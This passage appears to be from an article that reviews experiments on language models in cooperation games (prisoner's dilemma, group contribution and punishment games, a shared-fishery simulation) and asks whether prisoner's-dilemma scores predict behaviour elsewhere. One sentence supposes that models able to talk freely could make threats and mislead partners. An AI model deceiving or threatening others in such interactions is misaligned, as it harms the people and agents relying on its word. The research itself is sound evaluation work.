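The models were told to maximise points throughout, so these differences come from the institutions. The poor results for reputation are evidence against the explanation that words such as "mediator" and "contract" simply suggested cooperation, because a description of a partner's past conduct is just as suggestive. In their written reasoning, the models mostly justified their choices by their own payoffs and by equilibrium play.

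In theory, reputation should have worked better than it did, and extra information about partners' partners made the results worse. The models cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the last round than with one who had no history. They also cooperated more when another round was less likely, when they should have cooperated less. Gao and Raffo found the opposite problem, too much cooperation with changing partners, but they used open models in a different set-up. In both studies, the models handled changing partners differently from people.

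Tewolde and colleagues set the chance of another round in the prisoner's dilemma at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and found that it made no difference when the partner was fixed. All three values are above 2/3, the point at which even a cautious player does better to cooperate in this game, so a strategic player had no reason to change. The result is therefore not evidence that the models failed to reason about the future. A value such as 0.3 would have tested whether they did.

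The average score can also be high when the split is unequal. Under contracts, the version of Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have scored under full cooperation, while Claude scored 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice. A community that valued equality might prefer the mediator, because the same two models scored 0.85 and 0.86 with it.

Sanctions worked less well when the models had to impose them. In Bin Tareaf's group game, four copies of a model each received 20 points a round and chose how much to put into a common fund. In one version, they could then spend 1 point to take 3 from another player. This option usually raises contributions among people. Among the models, it lowered final-round contributions in four of nine cases, and the paper reports no significant increases. Most groups punished in nearly every run. The models that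 spent the most on punishment had the largest falls in contributions, but punishment may not have caused them, since falling contributions may also have provoked more punishment.

A model can respond to a binding contract more easily than to punishment, because the contract changes the payoffs before anyone moves and the model needs only to compare two numbers. Punishment changes behaviour only if players aim it at defectors and the targets understand why they are losing points. In the river simulation of Shi and colleagues, changing the payoffs also worked better than instructing the models.

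### Larger groups and shared resources

Few people would care how a model plays the prisoner's dilemma if it told us nothing about other situations. The best way to find out is to put the same models through both. Bin Tareaf's results allow this for eleven models, and these five show the range:

| Model | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Share contributed to the group, round 1 | Share contributed, round 10 |
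|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 95% | 15% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 85% | 50% | 50% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 50% | 99% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 7% | 50% | 89% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The model that never cooperated in the two-player dilemma gave everything in a group of four, while one of the most cooperative models in the dilemma ended by giving nothing to the group. Across all eleven models, the correlation between cooperation in the dilemma and final contributions to the group is about −0.3. Eleven models are too few to establish a negative relationship, but using the two-player game to choose a model for the group would have worked no better than chance.

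These were small models, and several also changed their play when the prompt listed the actions in a different order. A score that depends on such details can't be expected to predict much. Stronger models were more consistent in Affonso's study, at least between similar games. GPT-5 Nano, which hardly ever cooperated, also trusted least in games where one player sends money and hopes to get some back, while Claude Opus 4.5 ranked near the top for both cooperation and trust. But cooperation did not predict how much a model demanded in bargaining. Akata and colleagues had found a similar gap with GPT-4, which did well in the prisoner's dilemma but badly in a game where two players with different preferences must settle on the same option.

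In *CoopEval*, the models did best in the prisoner's dilemma. In a three-player contribution game that was also repeated, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and the Qwen model often defected in the first round. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that the prisoner's dilemma is easier because it is simple or because the models' training data contains so much about it. If so, a good score in the prisoner's dilemma overstates how well a model will cooperate elsewhere.

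There is also reason to expect any model to behave differently in large groups, because a player can't withhold a contribution from the defectors without also withholding it from the cooperators. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) notes that reputation systems and strategies like tit for tat are harder to apply in its many-player games.

GovSim, a simulation in which language models draw on a common resource, measures how sustainably they use it. Overuse in one round leaves less for later rounds, whereas the payoffs in the iterated prisoner's dilemma stay the same however the players behave. A cooperation rate from the prisoner's dilemma therefore doesn't measure how well a model estimates regrowth or whether it holds back as a resource runs low. A model that reciprocates perfectly could still ruin a fishery by misjudging how fast the fish breed, and a model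 that defects in a ten-round game might take less from the fishery because the stock is falling.

We have even less evidence about how models play when they can talk freely. They could then make promises, threaten and mislead, but the experiments above allowed at most a proposal and a vote. Affonso lists negotiation in ordinary language among the things still to test. The *GT-HarmBench* results suggest that it would affect the models' choices, since even replacing bare payoffs with a realistic story changed what they chose.

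### The case for keeping the simple game

The two-player game remains useful for finding out why a model behaves as it does. If a simulated fishery collapses, the models may have been greedy, misread the rules, lost track of a long conversation or made a mistake in arithmetic. In the prisoner's dilemma, we can calculate the best reply to a known opponent, change one line of the prompt and attribute any difference in play to that line. Bin Tareaf could detect the effect of the order of the actions only because everything else stayed the same. The tests also need little computing power. Bin Tareaf ran more than 9,000 games and simulations on a single consumer graphics card.

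Researchers could have learned more from most of the studies above by using the game's known thresholds. On the 9, 6, 3, 0 table, they could set the chance of another round at 0.3 and then at 0.8, below and above the 1/2 that cooperation requires, or add a guaranteed fine of 4 points for every defection. A model that reasons about incentives should play differently after either change, but not when the researcher swaps the order of the actions, renames them or divides every payoff by three.

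The iterated prisoner's dilemma can't replace tests in settings such as a fishery or a negotiation, where a model that passes may still behave differently. Failing it is still an early reason for doubt, because if a model's choices depend on which action the prompt lists first, its cooperation in a more complex simulation may depend on something just as trivial.
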